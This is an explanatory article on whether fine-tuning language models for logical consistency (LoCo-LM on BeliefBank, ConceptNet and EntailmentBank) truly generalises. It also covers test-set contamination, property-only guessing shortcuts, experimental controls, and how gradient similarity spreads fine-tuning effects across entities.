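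The semantic loss did better than cross-entropy when labels were scarce. With 5% of the facts for training, overall F1 was 0.81 with the semantic loss and 0.72 with cross-entropy, and self-consistency was 0.92 and 0.82, respectively. But the semantic loss left overall F1 the same as untrained Macaw's and lowered consequent F1 from 0.90 to 0.83. At 10%, the two methods were close, with cross-entropy slightly ahead on facts and the semantic loss slightly ahead on consistency.

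Differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence here. Calanzone and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, and different teams obtained different scores even for the untrained model. Kassner and colleagues measured its F1 at about 0.69, Mitchell and colleagues at 0.83, and Calanzone and colleagues at 0.81.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3.1

Calanzone and colleagues then moved to larger models and tried three versions of the semantic loss on Llama 2 7B: the negation rule alone, the factual implication alone, and the combined rule. Each score below is an average over four ways of asking for an answer, such as "yes" or "no" and "true" or "false". Negation consistency is the share of statements on which the model's answers satisfy the negation rule.

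| Model and training | Factuality | Self-consistency on implications | Negation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 7B, two examples in the prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Llama 2 70B, untrained | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B, cross-entropy on all facts | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B, negation rule | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B, factual implication | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
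| Llama 2 7B, combined rule | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, combined rule | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The implication-trained model has nearly perfect scores for factuality and self-consistency, but it almost never distinguishes a statement from its negation. For example, it might accept both "a sparrow is a bird" and "a sparrow is not a bird". The model may simply answer "yes" to everything, which would explain its 0.01 on negation and its perfect scores on positive rules. It would also explain the factuality score if the test contained only true facts.

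It therefore matters whether the test contained only true facts, and the description of the test is ambiguous. Calanzone and colleagues write that they tested the Llama models on consequent-only facts, but they label the detailed results as covering the whole test set. They don't give the proportion of true facts in either case.

The detailed results allow an estimate of the proportion of tested facts that are true. With examples in the prompt and "correct" or "incorrect" as the answers, Llama 2 7B appears to have said "correct" to everything. It scored 0.00 on negation, 0.28 on self-consistency and 0.44 on factuality. If a proportion t of the facts is true, a model that always says "correct" scores 2t/(1 + t) on factuality. Setting this equal to 0.44 gives t = 0.28, so about 28% of the tested facts would be true.

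Implication consistency scores also support this reading. This measure resembles self-consistency, but it takes the antecedent's truth from the reference list rather than from the model. The model that appears to always answer "correct" scored 0.64, while the negation-trained model, which rejected essentially every true fact in the same format, scored 0.35. The scores add up to 0.99, close to the total of 1 expected if one model satisfies every rule with a true consequent and the other satisfies every rule with a false one.

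The implication-trained model scored 0.98 on factuality and 0.99 on self-consistency in that format. If most of the facts were false, it must have rejected nearly all the false ones while ignoring the word "not". Nothing in its training depended on that word, because the factual implication contains no negated statements. These scores don't establish that the model applied rules to the new entities, since it could have separated many of the true facts from the false ones using the property alone.

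Training on negation alone produced a different trivial solution. When the possible answers were "yes" and "no", the model scored a perfect 1.00 on negation consistency but only 0.44 on factuality. These scores fit a model that answers "yes" to every plain statement and "no" to every statement containing "not". Such a model would satisfy the negation rule for any entity without having learned any facts about it.

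The combined rule blocks both of these solutions, because to satisfy it the model must take account of "not" and get the facts right. Negation consistency rose to 0.82, but factuality was 0.75, well below the implication-trained model's 0.98. Calanzone and colleagues regard such trade-offs as normal when a model trains for several objectives at once. The combined model averaged 0.80 across all the measures, compared with 0.55 for the untrained model with ten times as many parameters.

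The combined rule also held up better when the answer words changed. Training used two answer formats, apparently "true/false" and "yes/no". The negation-trained model scored 0.92 and 1.00 on negation in these formats, but 0.01 and 0.00 with "correct/incorrect" and "right/wrong", so what it learned about negation did not transfer to new answer words, let alone new entities. The combined model scored between 0.76 and 0.91 in all four formats.

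Cross-entropy again performed badly, and a shortage of consequents can't be the reason this time, because the training data included them. Factuality was 0.21, whereas Macaw reached 0.97 with only 75% of the same facts. Training also seems to have made the model worse at predicting text in general. Its *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 52 to 117. The LoCo versions of Llama 2 had perplexities between 62 and 67, which Calanzone and colleagues consider no loss of fluency. Because the cross-entropy run failed, comparing it with the semantic loss is less informative for Llama than for Macaw.

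### From classes to subclasses in ConceptNet

Another experiment tested whether properties taught for a class carry over to its subclasses. Calanzone and colleagues took six classes from ConceptNet: human, dog, cat, mammal, car and boat. They wrote 1,227 rules about these classes, such as one linking the fact that a dog is a mammal to the fact that it can be the mother of a puppy, and trained Llama 2 7B with the combined rule. The training data also included properties that the classes lack, such as being able to live underwater in the case of humans. They then tested the model on 432 subclasses, assuming it already knew which class each belonged to.

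| | Untrained | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Implication consistency | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Self-consistency on implications | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Negation consistency | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Reverse implication | 0.84 | 0.59 |

The test used only facts that a subclass shares with its parent class, so every tested property was one that the subclass has. A model could therefore raise its factuality by answering "yes" more often. If all the facts are true, precision is always 1, and an F1 of 0.72 means that the model accepted roughly 56% of them, up from about 12% before training. Without properties that the subclasses lack, the test can't show whether the model applied the right properties to the subclasses or became more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

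Negation consistency rose to 0.42, which is some evidence that the model was not simply answering "yes" to everything, since that would have scored zero. But that is only about half its level on BeliefBank.

The reverse implication score fell from 0.84 to 0.59. It covers reversed rules such as "if X is not an animal, X is not a bird", which is logically equivalent to "if X is a bird, X is an animal". Models that reject nearly everything do very well on this measure. On BeliefBank, the negation-trained Llama scored 1.00 on it in a format where its factuality was 0.00. The untrained model accepted few of the ConceptNet facts, so its 0.84 may have come largely from answering "no". Training could therefore have lowered the score just by making the model answer "yes" more often, without any loss of logical ability.

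### Chains of reasoning in EntailmentBank

Calanzone and colleagues also tested the Llama 2 models they had trained on BeliefBank, without further training, on material further from the training data. They used 302 short scientific arguments from EntailmentBank, containing 805 inferences and 2,635 statements. In one argument, "melting is a kind of phase change" and "the ice melts" together imply that the ice undergoes a phase change. Since phase changes do not change mass, it follows that the mass of the ice will not change.

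A model breaks an inference when it accepts all the premises but not the conclusion. Averaged over two answer formats, the untrained model's consistency fell from 0.87 for the shallowest arguments to 0.63 for those five levels deep. The implication-trained model stayed at 0.98 at every depth. The combined model stayed at 0.68 or 0.69, so it was more consistent than the untrained model on deep arguments but less consistent on shallow ones.

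Every statement in this test is true. A model that accepts all of them cannot break an inference, so the counts of the models' answers matter as much as their consistency. These are the results when the possible answers were "yes" and "no":

| Llama 2 7B | "Yes" | "No" | Invalid | Consistency at depth 1 | Consistency at depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,188 | 6 | 1,441 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
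| Negation rule | 2,538 | 0 | 97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Factual implication | 2,557 | 0 | 78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Combined rule | 2,079 | 486 | 70 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Neither the implication-trained model nor the negation-trained model ever answered "no", and the two had the same consistency even though the negation-trained model had not trained on implications. Only the combined model answered "no" more than a handful of times, which could only lower its score on this test. More than half of the untrained model's answers were invalid, which accounted for much of its poor performance, so learning the required format would have improved its score on deep arguments too.

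With "true" and "false" as the answers, the implication-trained model rejected 194 statements, and its consistency was still about 0.97. The negation-trained model gave 1,695 invalid answers, and its consistency fell to between 0.03 and 0.05. In the September 2024 preprint, Calanzone and colleagues advised readers to interpret the EntailmentBank results with caution, partly because predictions varied with the prompt. The results section of the published version omits this warning. Adding false conclusions to the test would show whether the implication-trained model can follow an argument, since accepting everything would then lower its score.

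The newest model in any of these experiments is Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, and Calanzone and colleagues tested it only on BeliefBank. Its scores after combined-rule training closely match those of Llama 2 7B, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to one model. It is still unknown whether the effect would appear in today's much stronger models, or if independent researchers repeated the study. The code and data are public, so another team could rerun the tests with better-tuned cross-entropy baselines and more false statements.

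## How to tell generalisation from memorised test answers

Calanzone and colleagues suspected "cheating" in models trained on 75% of the facts. Cheating can explain correct answers about the daffodil, whose labels were in the training data, but not about the sparrow, which no training fact mentioned.

Answers can leak from training into a test in three ways. The training data may contain the test fact, perhaps in other words. It may contain a different fact that trivially gives the answer, as "Paris is the capital of France" does for "France has Paris as its capital". Or the answer may depend on the property alone. For example, "is a flower" is false of every animal, so a model that has learned to reject it can answer correctly about any animal. Replacing an albatross with a sparrow in the question therefore doesn't create a new test.

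### Questions the model has already seen

In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) searched three popular general-knowledge datasets for test questions that repeated training questions. None matched word for word, but annotators who checked 1,000 test questions from each dataset found that between 27.5% and 33.6% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training data. Most of these pairs differed by only a word or two. In a pair about who voices Max in *A Goofy Movie*, for example, the test question used "plays" where the training question used "does".

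Lewis and colleagues then scored models separately on repeated and new questions. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on one of the sets, Natural Questions:

| Method | All | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, answering from its weights | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| T5-11B, answering from its weights | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
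| Fusion-in-Decoder, which also searches Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Simply copying answers scored slightly higher overall than BART, so BART's overall score is weak evidence of even modest general knowledge. The last column is the most informative, but a yes-no test such as BeliefBank has no equivalent because both possible answers always appear in training.

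Training on test questions raises scores a great deal. In an experiment from *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.5% on six reasoning tests after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. Fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the tests gave 53.3%. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%, so including the leaked tests gave more than half as large an improvement with about 1% of the data.

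Developers try to filter test questions out of their training data, mostly by searching for shared wording. This can miss *semantic duplicates*, which are items that teach a model to solve a test problem without sharing its wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They searched all the data from after pretraining and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, and used other language models to judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a collection from programming competitions. All the standard filters together removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

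Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how such duplicates affect scores. They used MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, and had found no duplicates of its problems in the Olmo data. When they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the problems, accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, as high as on the half with duplicates. Fine-tuning on similar texts that weren't duplicates made almost no difference. In a more realistic mixture, with four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 percentage points in three models.

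They call it *shallow generalisation* when gains reach new items from the same test but not related tests. The evidence that gains don't reach related tests is weaker. Accuracy on the related test for MuSR stayed flat, but Olmo 3 was already close to guessing on it. Duplicates of MBPP raised the score on a related programming test from 55% to 67%.

Training on the first half of the MuSR problems raised the score on the second half by about 20 points, even though the answers to the second half had not been leaked. This is a reason for caution about any test on unseen entities. The 85 BeliefBank entities raise a similar concern, because the questions about them use the same properties and wording as the training questions.

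### Facts that give away other facts

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as links between entities, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, United States). To test a model, researchers hide one entity in some of the links and have the model rank all entities as candidates for it. The usual score is the *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct entity. The score is 1 if the correct entity always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

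In *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015), Toutanova and Chen found that many test facts had near-copies in the training data. In FB15K, a subset of the database Freebase, 80.9% of test facts linked two entities that a training fact already linked. The share was 94.0% in WN18, a subset of the dictionary database WordNet. A simple model that used only these direct links scored 0.779 on FB15K, while their best model that learned a vector for each entity scored 0.562. After they removed duplicate and inverse relations, along with every test fact whose entities were already linked in training, the simple model's score fell to 0.063.

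*Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017) tested a program that learned only which relations are inverses of each other. Given that "feline" is a broader term for "cat", it could work out that "cat" is a narrower term for "feline". The program scored 0.963 on WN18, beating all the neural networks in the comparison, and 0.660 on FB15K. On the repaired FB15K it scored 0.010.

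WN18 was harder to repair. After Dettmers and colleagues removed its inverse relations in the same way, their program still scored 0.35, compared with 0.43 for their neural network. The procedure had not removed symmetric relations such as "similar to", which are their own inverses.

The program did apply a rule to facts outside its training data. WN18 would have been a reasonable test of whether a model can learn inverses, but it was a poor test of anything more, because that one rule answered nearly every question. Whether an equivalent fact counts as a leak therefore depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If training includes "an albatross is able to fly", asking whether an albatross can fly tests a model's grasp of wording rather than its knowledge of birds.

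### Guessing from the property

Toutanova and Chen's repair left another shortcut in place. A method that ranks entities by how often they fill a given slot, and so places the United States high for any question about nationality, scored 0.235 on the repaired data. The best model with learned vectors scored 0.266, so most of its score could be matched without considering which entity the question was about.

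Levy and colleagues described the same problem in 2015 for classifiers that decide whether one word names a kind of another, as with "cat" and "animal". The classifiers mostly learned which words are typical categories, an effect known as *lexical memorisation*. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on the correct pairs dog–animal, cat–animal and cow–animal and may then accept any word paired with "animal". Models in *HyperLex* (2016) gave even "plant" a high score as a kind of animal.

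*Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) revealed the shortcut by adding mismatched pairs to a test, each combining a word with another word's category. The best trained classifier's average precision dropped from 0.995 to 0.575, where 1 means that every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one.

Levy and colleagues proposed giving the training and test sets of word pairs entirely different vocabularies. BeliefBank facts are also pairs, with an entity in place of the first word and a property in place of the second. Testing on new entities changes only the first part, so it doesn't rule out lexical memorisation, which comes from the second.

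Knowledge graph researchers had the same problem when they began testing models on new entities. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024) gives the example of predicting who is married to John. If the wrong candidates are random entities, many won't be people, so a model can do well just by recognising people. The remedy is to choose wrong candidates of the right type. *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) found another shortcut in almost all such tests. A fixed formula that measures how closely two entities are connected, ignoring what the connections mean, was competitive with trained models.

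An invented example shows how well property-only guessing can score. Suppose a researcher trains a model on the seven LoCo-LM entities (albatross, computer, ant, adder, ape, cypress and daffodil) and tests it on ten animals: sparrow, robin, penguin, bat, salmon, frog, lizard, spider, cow and dog. For each of four properties, a property-only guesser gives whichever answer was more common in training. Ants count as flightless here.

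| Property | True in training | Guess | True in the test | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an animal | 4 of 7 | Yes | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| Is a flower | 1 of 7 | No | 0 of 10 | 10 |
| Is a bird | 1 of 7 | No | 3 of 10 | 7 |
| Can fly | 1 of 7 | No | 3 of 10 | 7 |

The guesser gets 34 of 40 questions right, or 85%, without using the animals' names. It accepts ten statements, all of them true, and misses the other six true ones, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.625 and its F1 is a respectable 0.77. It is even perfectly self-consistent on rules such as "if X is an animal, X is not a flower".

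If a share q of the test entities has a property, giving the same answer for every entity scores either q or 1 − q on that property. Guessing from the property alone therefore works best when the test entities are alike, and 76 of the 85 entities in the LoCo-LM test are animals. The baselines in the 2024 version of that study, ConCoRD and untrained Macaw, don't show how well such guessing would do. Calculating its score would require only the labels.

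The guesser is wrong on six questions: whether the sparrow, robin and penguin are birds, and whether the sparrow, robin and bat can fly. These questions alone make a poor test because the correct answer is always "yes", so a model that always says "yes" would score 100%. The researcher can fix this by pairing each with a question about the same property whose answer is "no". For "is a bird", these could be about the bat, salmon and cow, and for "can fly", about the penguin, frog and dog. Any model that gives a fixed answer for each property then scores exactly 50% on the twelve questions.

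Even on this balanced test, a higher score doesn't mean that a model relies more on the rule. A model that already knows these animals gets all twelve right. A model that recognises birds but strictly follows the rule "if X is a bird, X can fly", answering "no" for any other animal, gets ten right. Its mistakes on the penguin and the bat are the best evidence that it is using the rule.

### Cues that nobody planned

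Balancing the answers for each property removes one cue, but there may be many others. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on artificial logic problems. Each prompt listed some adjectives that were true of Alice and some rules, such as "if smart, evil", and BERT had to decide whether another adjective followed. The words' ordinary meanings were irrelevant, so prior knowledge could not help. Zhang and colleagues also worked out by hand a set of weights for BERT that solves every problem of this kind, which shows that the model was large enough for the task.

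"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" tested BERT on logic problems generated in two ways, one choosing the rules first and the other choosing the answers first. After training on rules-first problems, BERT scored at least 95.5% on new ones at every depth up to six steps of reasoning. It scored only 57.3% on answers-first problems that needed six steps, although the logic was the same and guessing would score 50% on average.

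One cue was the number of rules in the prompt. Adding a rule can add conclusions but never remove them, so the answer is more often "true" in problems with many rules. It was "true" in 92.7% of rules-first problems with 80 rules. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the answers for most rule counts and retrained BERT, its score on the six-step, answers-first problems rose to 68.1%. Removing several cues at once quickly becomes impractical, because for one combination of three cues they would have had to generate at least 56 times as many problems as they kept.

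Since nobody can list every cue, it is more practical to write a second test by a different method and check whether the model scores as well on it. For example, BERT would have seemed to have learned logic if it had been tested only on rules-first problems.

### Controls and their limits

Each control below rules out some explanations for a correct answer and leaves others open.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
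|---|---|---|
| Testing on new entities | Recall of fine-tuning labels for those entities | Property-only guessing, knowledge from pretraining |
| Testing on new properties | A default answer learned for that property | Defaults carried over from similar properties |
| Testing on new rules | Learning each tested rule separately | Rules known from pretraining or implied by trained ones |
| Exceptions, such as penguins | Strict use of the rule, if the model gets them right | Memory of the exception, or a habit of saying "no" |
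| Negated questions | Accepting any statement that combines familiar words | Reversing the answer whenever "not" appears |
| Changing the antecedent | Answers that ignore the entity's category | Word association, resemblance to training entities |
| Testing the model before fine-tuning | Crediting fine-tuning with answers the model already gave | Fine-tuning that only brings out existing knowledge |
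| Invented names | Stored facts about the entity | Hints in the name, property-only guessing |
| Arbitrary labels | Stored answers to the question | Resemblance between entities |

If a researcher splits the data by property and keeps "can fly" out of training, the model can't learn a default answer for it, but it can't learn the rule "if X is a bird, X can fly" from training either. To test that rule on new entities, the researcher has to include "can fly" in training and balance it, with as many entities that fly as ones that don't. Even balanced data may not be enough. *Hypernyms under Siege* notes that "device" in training and "appliance" in the test have similar vectors, so a classifier may learn which region of the vector space contains category words. "Has wings" could similarly reveal the answer to "can fly".

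Even when the data are split by rule, a test rule may follow from the training rules. For example, "if X is a sparrow, X is an animal" may be absent from training but follow from "if X is a sparrow, X is a bird" and "if X is a bird, X is an animal". The researcher also has to exclude from the test any rule that the training rules imply.

A correct answer about an exception may not show generalisation. In the invented example, the property-only guesser gets the penguin right because it answers "can't fly" for everything. Asking about the sparrow as well rules out that guesser, but prior knowledge of both birds could still explain correct answers.

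Negation helps to separate knowing a fact from associating its words. *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis* (2022) describes a test of whether models still complete a sentence with "fly" after it changes from what a bird can do to what it cannot do. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, applied the idea to invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. They fine-tuned models on ten phrasings of each fact and calculated two ratios:

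comparison ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital of Andoria is") / P(another city | "The capital of Andoria is")

negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital of Andoria is not")

The comparison ratio and the negation ratio should both be well above 1 for a model that knows the fact. The comparison ratio was high, but the negation ratio was close to 1, so the models were about as likely to continue with "Copperton" after "is not" as after "is". Llama 3 8B answered all the simple questions about these facts correctly but only 39% of the questions that required combining two facts. Zhang, Li and Wu then trained it on passages that linked each country to its capital indirectly, for example by giving both the same colour. It still answered every simple question correctly, and its score on the two-fact questions rose to 92.5%, so the simple questions alone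 would not have shown how much better it had become at using the facts.

Changing the antecedent tests the rule more directly. A researcher can fine-tune two copies of a model on identical data, except that one copy learns "a dax is a bird" and the other "a dax is a fish", then ask both whether a dax can fly:

D = P("yes" | trained on "bird") − P("yes" | trained on "fish")

D is zero for a model that guesses from the property alone, and any general drift towards "yes" cancels out. Anything the name "dax" suggests also cancels out, which matters because even invented names carry hints. "Copperton", for example, sounds like a town. If D is clearly positive, the category affected the answers, but the model may have relied on how often "bird" and "fly" occur together in pretraining text instead of applying the rule.

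Arbitrary labels, such as Mehri and Schütze's "crab" for European places, address the possibility that a model memorised the test answers. But a model might still have labelled Munich "crab" because it represents Munich as similar to Paris, without using the category "European".

Testing the model before fine-tuning shows which questions it can already answer, but a low score is harder to interpret. At that stage, Llama 2 may have already learned some of the facts but been marked wrong because its replies were in the wrong format.

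In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, so the models had no knowledge from pretraining. They invented people with random names and described family ties and friendships among them. For one group, the training text stated each relationship in both directions, as in "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For a second group, it gave only one direction. A third group appeared only in the prompts at test time. This design let them test separately whether a model remembered a stated fact, whether it could infer the missing direction, and whether it could do so for names it had never seen.

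With 2,000 training samples, models could infer more than 95% of the missing facts about people in the training text but almost none about new people in the prompt. With far more samples, they completed sentences about new people almost perfectly but inferred fewer than 5% of the missing facts about people in the training text. Their recall of stated facts had also dropped sharply, and Zhu and colleagues suggest this was because so many memorised names interfered with one another. A model that has learned a rule can therefore still fail a test of inference because it has forgotten the fact it needs to apply the rule to.

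## How an update about one entity changes answers about similar ones

A language model uses the same weights for every question, so fine-tuning it to say that an albatross can fly can also change its answers about sparrows, penguins and oaks. A short calculation gives the size of these changes.

### The effect of one training step

Let s_A be the model's internal score for answering "yes" to "Can an albatross fly?" and s_B its score for answering "yes" to "Can a sparrow fly?" The gradient ∇s_A is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which s_A rises as that weight increases. One step of cross-entropy training towards "yes" for the albatross changes the weights θ by

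Δθ = η(1 − p_A) ∇s_A

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and p_A is the probability the model already gives to "yes". The update is smaller when the model is more confident.

The sparrow's score depends on the same weights. If the step is small, the change in that score is approximately

Δs_B ≈ ∇s_B · Δθ = η(1 − p_A)(∇s_A · ∇s_B)

The last factor is the inner product of the two gradients, which is found by multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. When the albatross's score rises, the sparrow's score also rises if this product is positive, stays the same if it is zero, and falls if it is negative. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives a version of this formula, taken from Ren and Sutherland (2024), that covers every word a model could output. The approximation leaves out an error that grows with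 the square of the learning rate.

Training on rules changes only the part of this formula that comes from the loss, which sets which of the albatross's scores to push and how hard. How much of each push reaches the sparrow still depends on the inner products. So if the semantic loss and an ordinary label push the albatross's score equally hard, they affect the sparrow equally. This fits the Macaw results, where ordinary labels transferred to new entities as well as rules did once the training data included the consequents.

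Side effects can spread in the same way. In the earlier daffodil example, training on the plain implication raised the score for "is mortal" but slightly lowered the score for "is a flower". If the model's answers about tulips and daffodils have similar gradients, this training can also lower tulips' score for "is a flower".

### A worked example with four entities

Suppose a model represents each entity as a vector k of two numbers and computes the score for "can fly" with a *linear readout*, w·k, where w is a pair of weights. The gradient of the score with respect to w is k, so the inner product of two entities' gradients is the inner product of their vectors. The vectors below all have length 1, so this inner product equals their cosine similarity. The albatross's vector is (1, 0), so a step of 0.5 towards "can fly" for the albatross adds 0.5 × (1, 0) to w.

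| Entity | Vector | Cosine with albatross | Change in "can fly" score | Can it fly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albatross | (1, 0) | 1 | +0.5 | Yes |
| Sparrow | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | +0.4 | Yes |
| Penguin | (0.9, 0.436) | 0.9 | +0.45 | No |
| Oak | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | No |

The step improves the model's answer about the sparrow, but it worsens the answer about the penguin by more, because the penguin is closer to the albatross. A wrong label would affect answers about other birds just as easily. For example, training the model to say that albatrosses can't fly would lower the sparrow's score by 0.4.

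Adding the fact that penguins can't fly doesn't solve the problem here, because no choice of w gets the albatross, the penguin and the sparrow all right. The albatross's score is positive only if the first number in w is positive. The penguin's score is then negative only if the second number is below −2.06 times the first, which makes the sparrow's score negative too. Real models use vectors of a thousand numbers or more, which gives them much more room to separate penguins from birds that fly.

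The example contains no rule and nothing that represents the category "bird", though real representations may well encode that category. If one number in each vector were 1 for birds and 0 for everything else, a gradient step on the albatross would, through that number, raise every bird's score equally. The model would then appear to have learned "if X is a bird, X can fly". The gradient account therefore allows for rule-like behaviour.

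The formula covers a single small step, but fine-tuning takes many, and their effects add up neatly only if the inner products stay much the same throughout training. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 language tasks and found that it often holds when the task is framed as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the inner products change in size during fine-tuning but their overall pattern hardly changes. The table of inner products during training had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the initial one. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier work only assumed the model would stay close enough to its starting point, and adds a penalty during training to keep it there. The formula is therefore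 a reasonable first guess about LoCo-LMs, but Calanzone and colleagues report no gradient measurements that would confirm it.

### Changing the similarity on purpose

The best evidence that similarity itself matters comes from an experiment that varied how closely invented place names resembled real ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, that invented places were in various real countries, then tested whether it still knew which countries real places were in. Some invented names looked like real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". An intermediate group had city-like names with one or two pieces replaced by fragments of code.

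Before fine-tuning the model, researchers measured how similar its vectors for each kind of name were to its vectors for real cities. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

| Invented names | Mean cosine similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on real places (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
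| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million facts, the drop was 39 points for city-like names and at most 4 for random codes, although the model learned both sets perfectly. Replacing the country names with invented ones or codes left the drop almost unchanged.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with the same algebra as the worked example. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the inner product of the vectors for Bergadena and Milan. Their derivation assumes that these vectors stay fixed during training, but the vectors for real places moved, about twice as far with city-like names as with codes. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the theory only to predict which names do more damage, not how much damage they do.

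City-like names also share pieces of spelling with real ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similar meaning from that of similar spelling. Because the countries were assigned at random, the model had no pattern to extend to Milan, and the spread could only introduce errors. In BeliefBank, similar animals often share properties, and the same mechanism would produce correct answers when they do.

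### The similarity evidence for LoCo-LMs

In the 2024 version of their paper, Calanzone and colleagues assumed that knowledge had transferred to new entities through similarity. In the published version, they conjecture that high similarity between training and test facts made it possible to beat ConCoRD, a method that repairs answers afterwards. Both versions include a grid of cosine similarities between the seven training entities and the 85 test entities, calculated by averaging Macaw's vectors over the pieces of each entity's name. The grid's colour scale runs from 0 to about 0.6.

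Neither version compares the test entities' similarity to the training entities with the model's accuracy on them. If resemblance explains the transfer, the model should have improved most on the entities closest to a training entity. That improvement has to be measured against Macaw before fine-tuning, which already answered many of the questions correctly. The grid shows only that some test entities resemble some training entities, which is obvious from their names. A property-by-property comparison would be more informative, since resemblance to an albatross should make the model more accurate on whether a sparrow can fly and less accurate on whether a penguin can.

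Calanzone and colleagues compared whole sentences from BeliefBank with those from EntailmentBank, the collection of short scientific arguments. They used Llama 2 7B to turn 1,072 BeliefBank facts and 2,635 EntailmentBank statements into vectors, then found the statement closest to each fact. The similarity was above 0.80 for 41% of the facts, above 0.85 for 22% and above 0.90 for 2%.

These figures are difficult to interpret because taking the best of 2,635 matches favours high values and there is no baseline from unrelated sentences. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, even random codes had a similarity of 0.45 to real cities. That number doesn't carry over to another model, but it shows that a cosine well above zero can mean very little. The comparison also gives the share of training facts with a close match in the test, but the transfer claim depends on how many test statements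 have a close match in training. A single statement about birds could be the closest match for hundreds of BeliefBank facts while most of EntailmentBank resembled none of them.

### Why cosine similarity can mislead

Calanzone and colleagues themselves warn about these measurements, citing *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024). Steck and colleagues studied simple linear models and proved that the cosine similarities between learned vectors can be arbitrary. In some of these models, different sets of vectors are equally good solutions but have different cosines. In others, the cosines depend on the penalty the designer added to keep the weights small.

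If we halve the first number in each of the four entity vectors above and double the first number in w, every score stays the same, so the model gives the same answers. The cosine between the albatross and the sparrow falls from 0.8 to 0.55, but a training step on the albatross would still raise the sparrow's score by 80% as much as the albatross's own. The cosine no longer matches this percentage because it ignores the vectors' lengths, which affect the inner product.

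Steck and colleagues didn't extend their proofs to large language models, but they expect the problem to be at least as serious there because training combines several such penalties. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) reports a related distortion in BERT, where cosines between vectors understate the similarity of common words compared with human judgements. This could distort a grid that includes both "dog" and "oryx", because "dog" is much more common. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) links cosine's reliability to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to crowd into a few directions, and offers a simple check for whether cosine is reliable for a given model.

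### Comparing gradients instead

The formula for a training step contains gradients, so a natural approach is to compare the gradients directly. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for *knowledge editing*, in which a researcher changes one fact by altering a model's weights. For example, a model edited to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria should also say that he speaks Arabic. Editing methods succeed on the edited fact more than 90% of the time but struggle to reach 50% on its consequences.

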